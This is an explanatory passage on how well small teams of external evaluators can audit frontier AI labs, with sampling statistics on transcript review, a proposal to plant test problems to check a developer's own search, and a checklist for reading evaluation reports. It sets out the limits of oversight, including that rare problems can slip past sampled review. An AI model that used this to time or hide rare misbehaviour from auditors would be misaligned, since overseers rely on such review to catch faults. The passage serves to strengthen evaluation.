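Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In his experience, a small team finds real problems in the areas it has time to examine, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

The volume of material supports him. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need about 13 years to read them all. Many transcripts would take far longer than a minute, and that search covered only one kind of problem.

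A team of six doesn't have to read every transcript to find common problems. If 1% of transcripts contain a certain problem, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one transcript in 100,000 contains it, the chance falls to 0.3%. The team can therefore rule out common problems but not rare ones, and a single rare event might be enough to cause a catastrophe. For rare problems, the team would do better to test the developer's own search by planting examples of the problem among the transcripts and rereading a random sample of those the search cleared.

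Small teams can do good work on narrow questions. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks. The evaluators' report should still list what they did not have time to examine.

Krell wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable. The shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than money, since METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

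### A reader's checklist

A clean report that leaves most of these questions unanswered should hardly change a reader's mind about the model:

- What did the evaluator examine, and what did it not have time or permission to examine?
- Which conclusions depend on the developer's word, and how did the evaluator test it?
- Could the developer veto the report, and does the evaluator describe the redactions?
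- Has the evaluator ever published a finding that cost this developer money or time?
- Who verified the fixes, and did they try variations on the original attack?
- Did a second evaluator with different methods examine the same thing before seeing the first one's results?
- How many planted problems did the evaluator find, and how difficult were they?
- What has come to light since the evaluation, and should the evaluator have found it?
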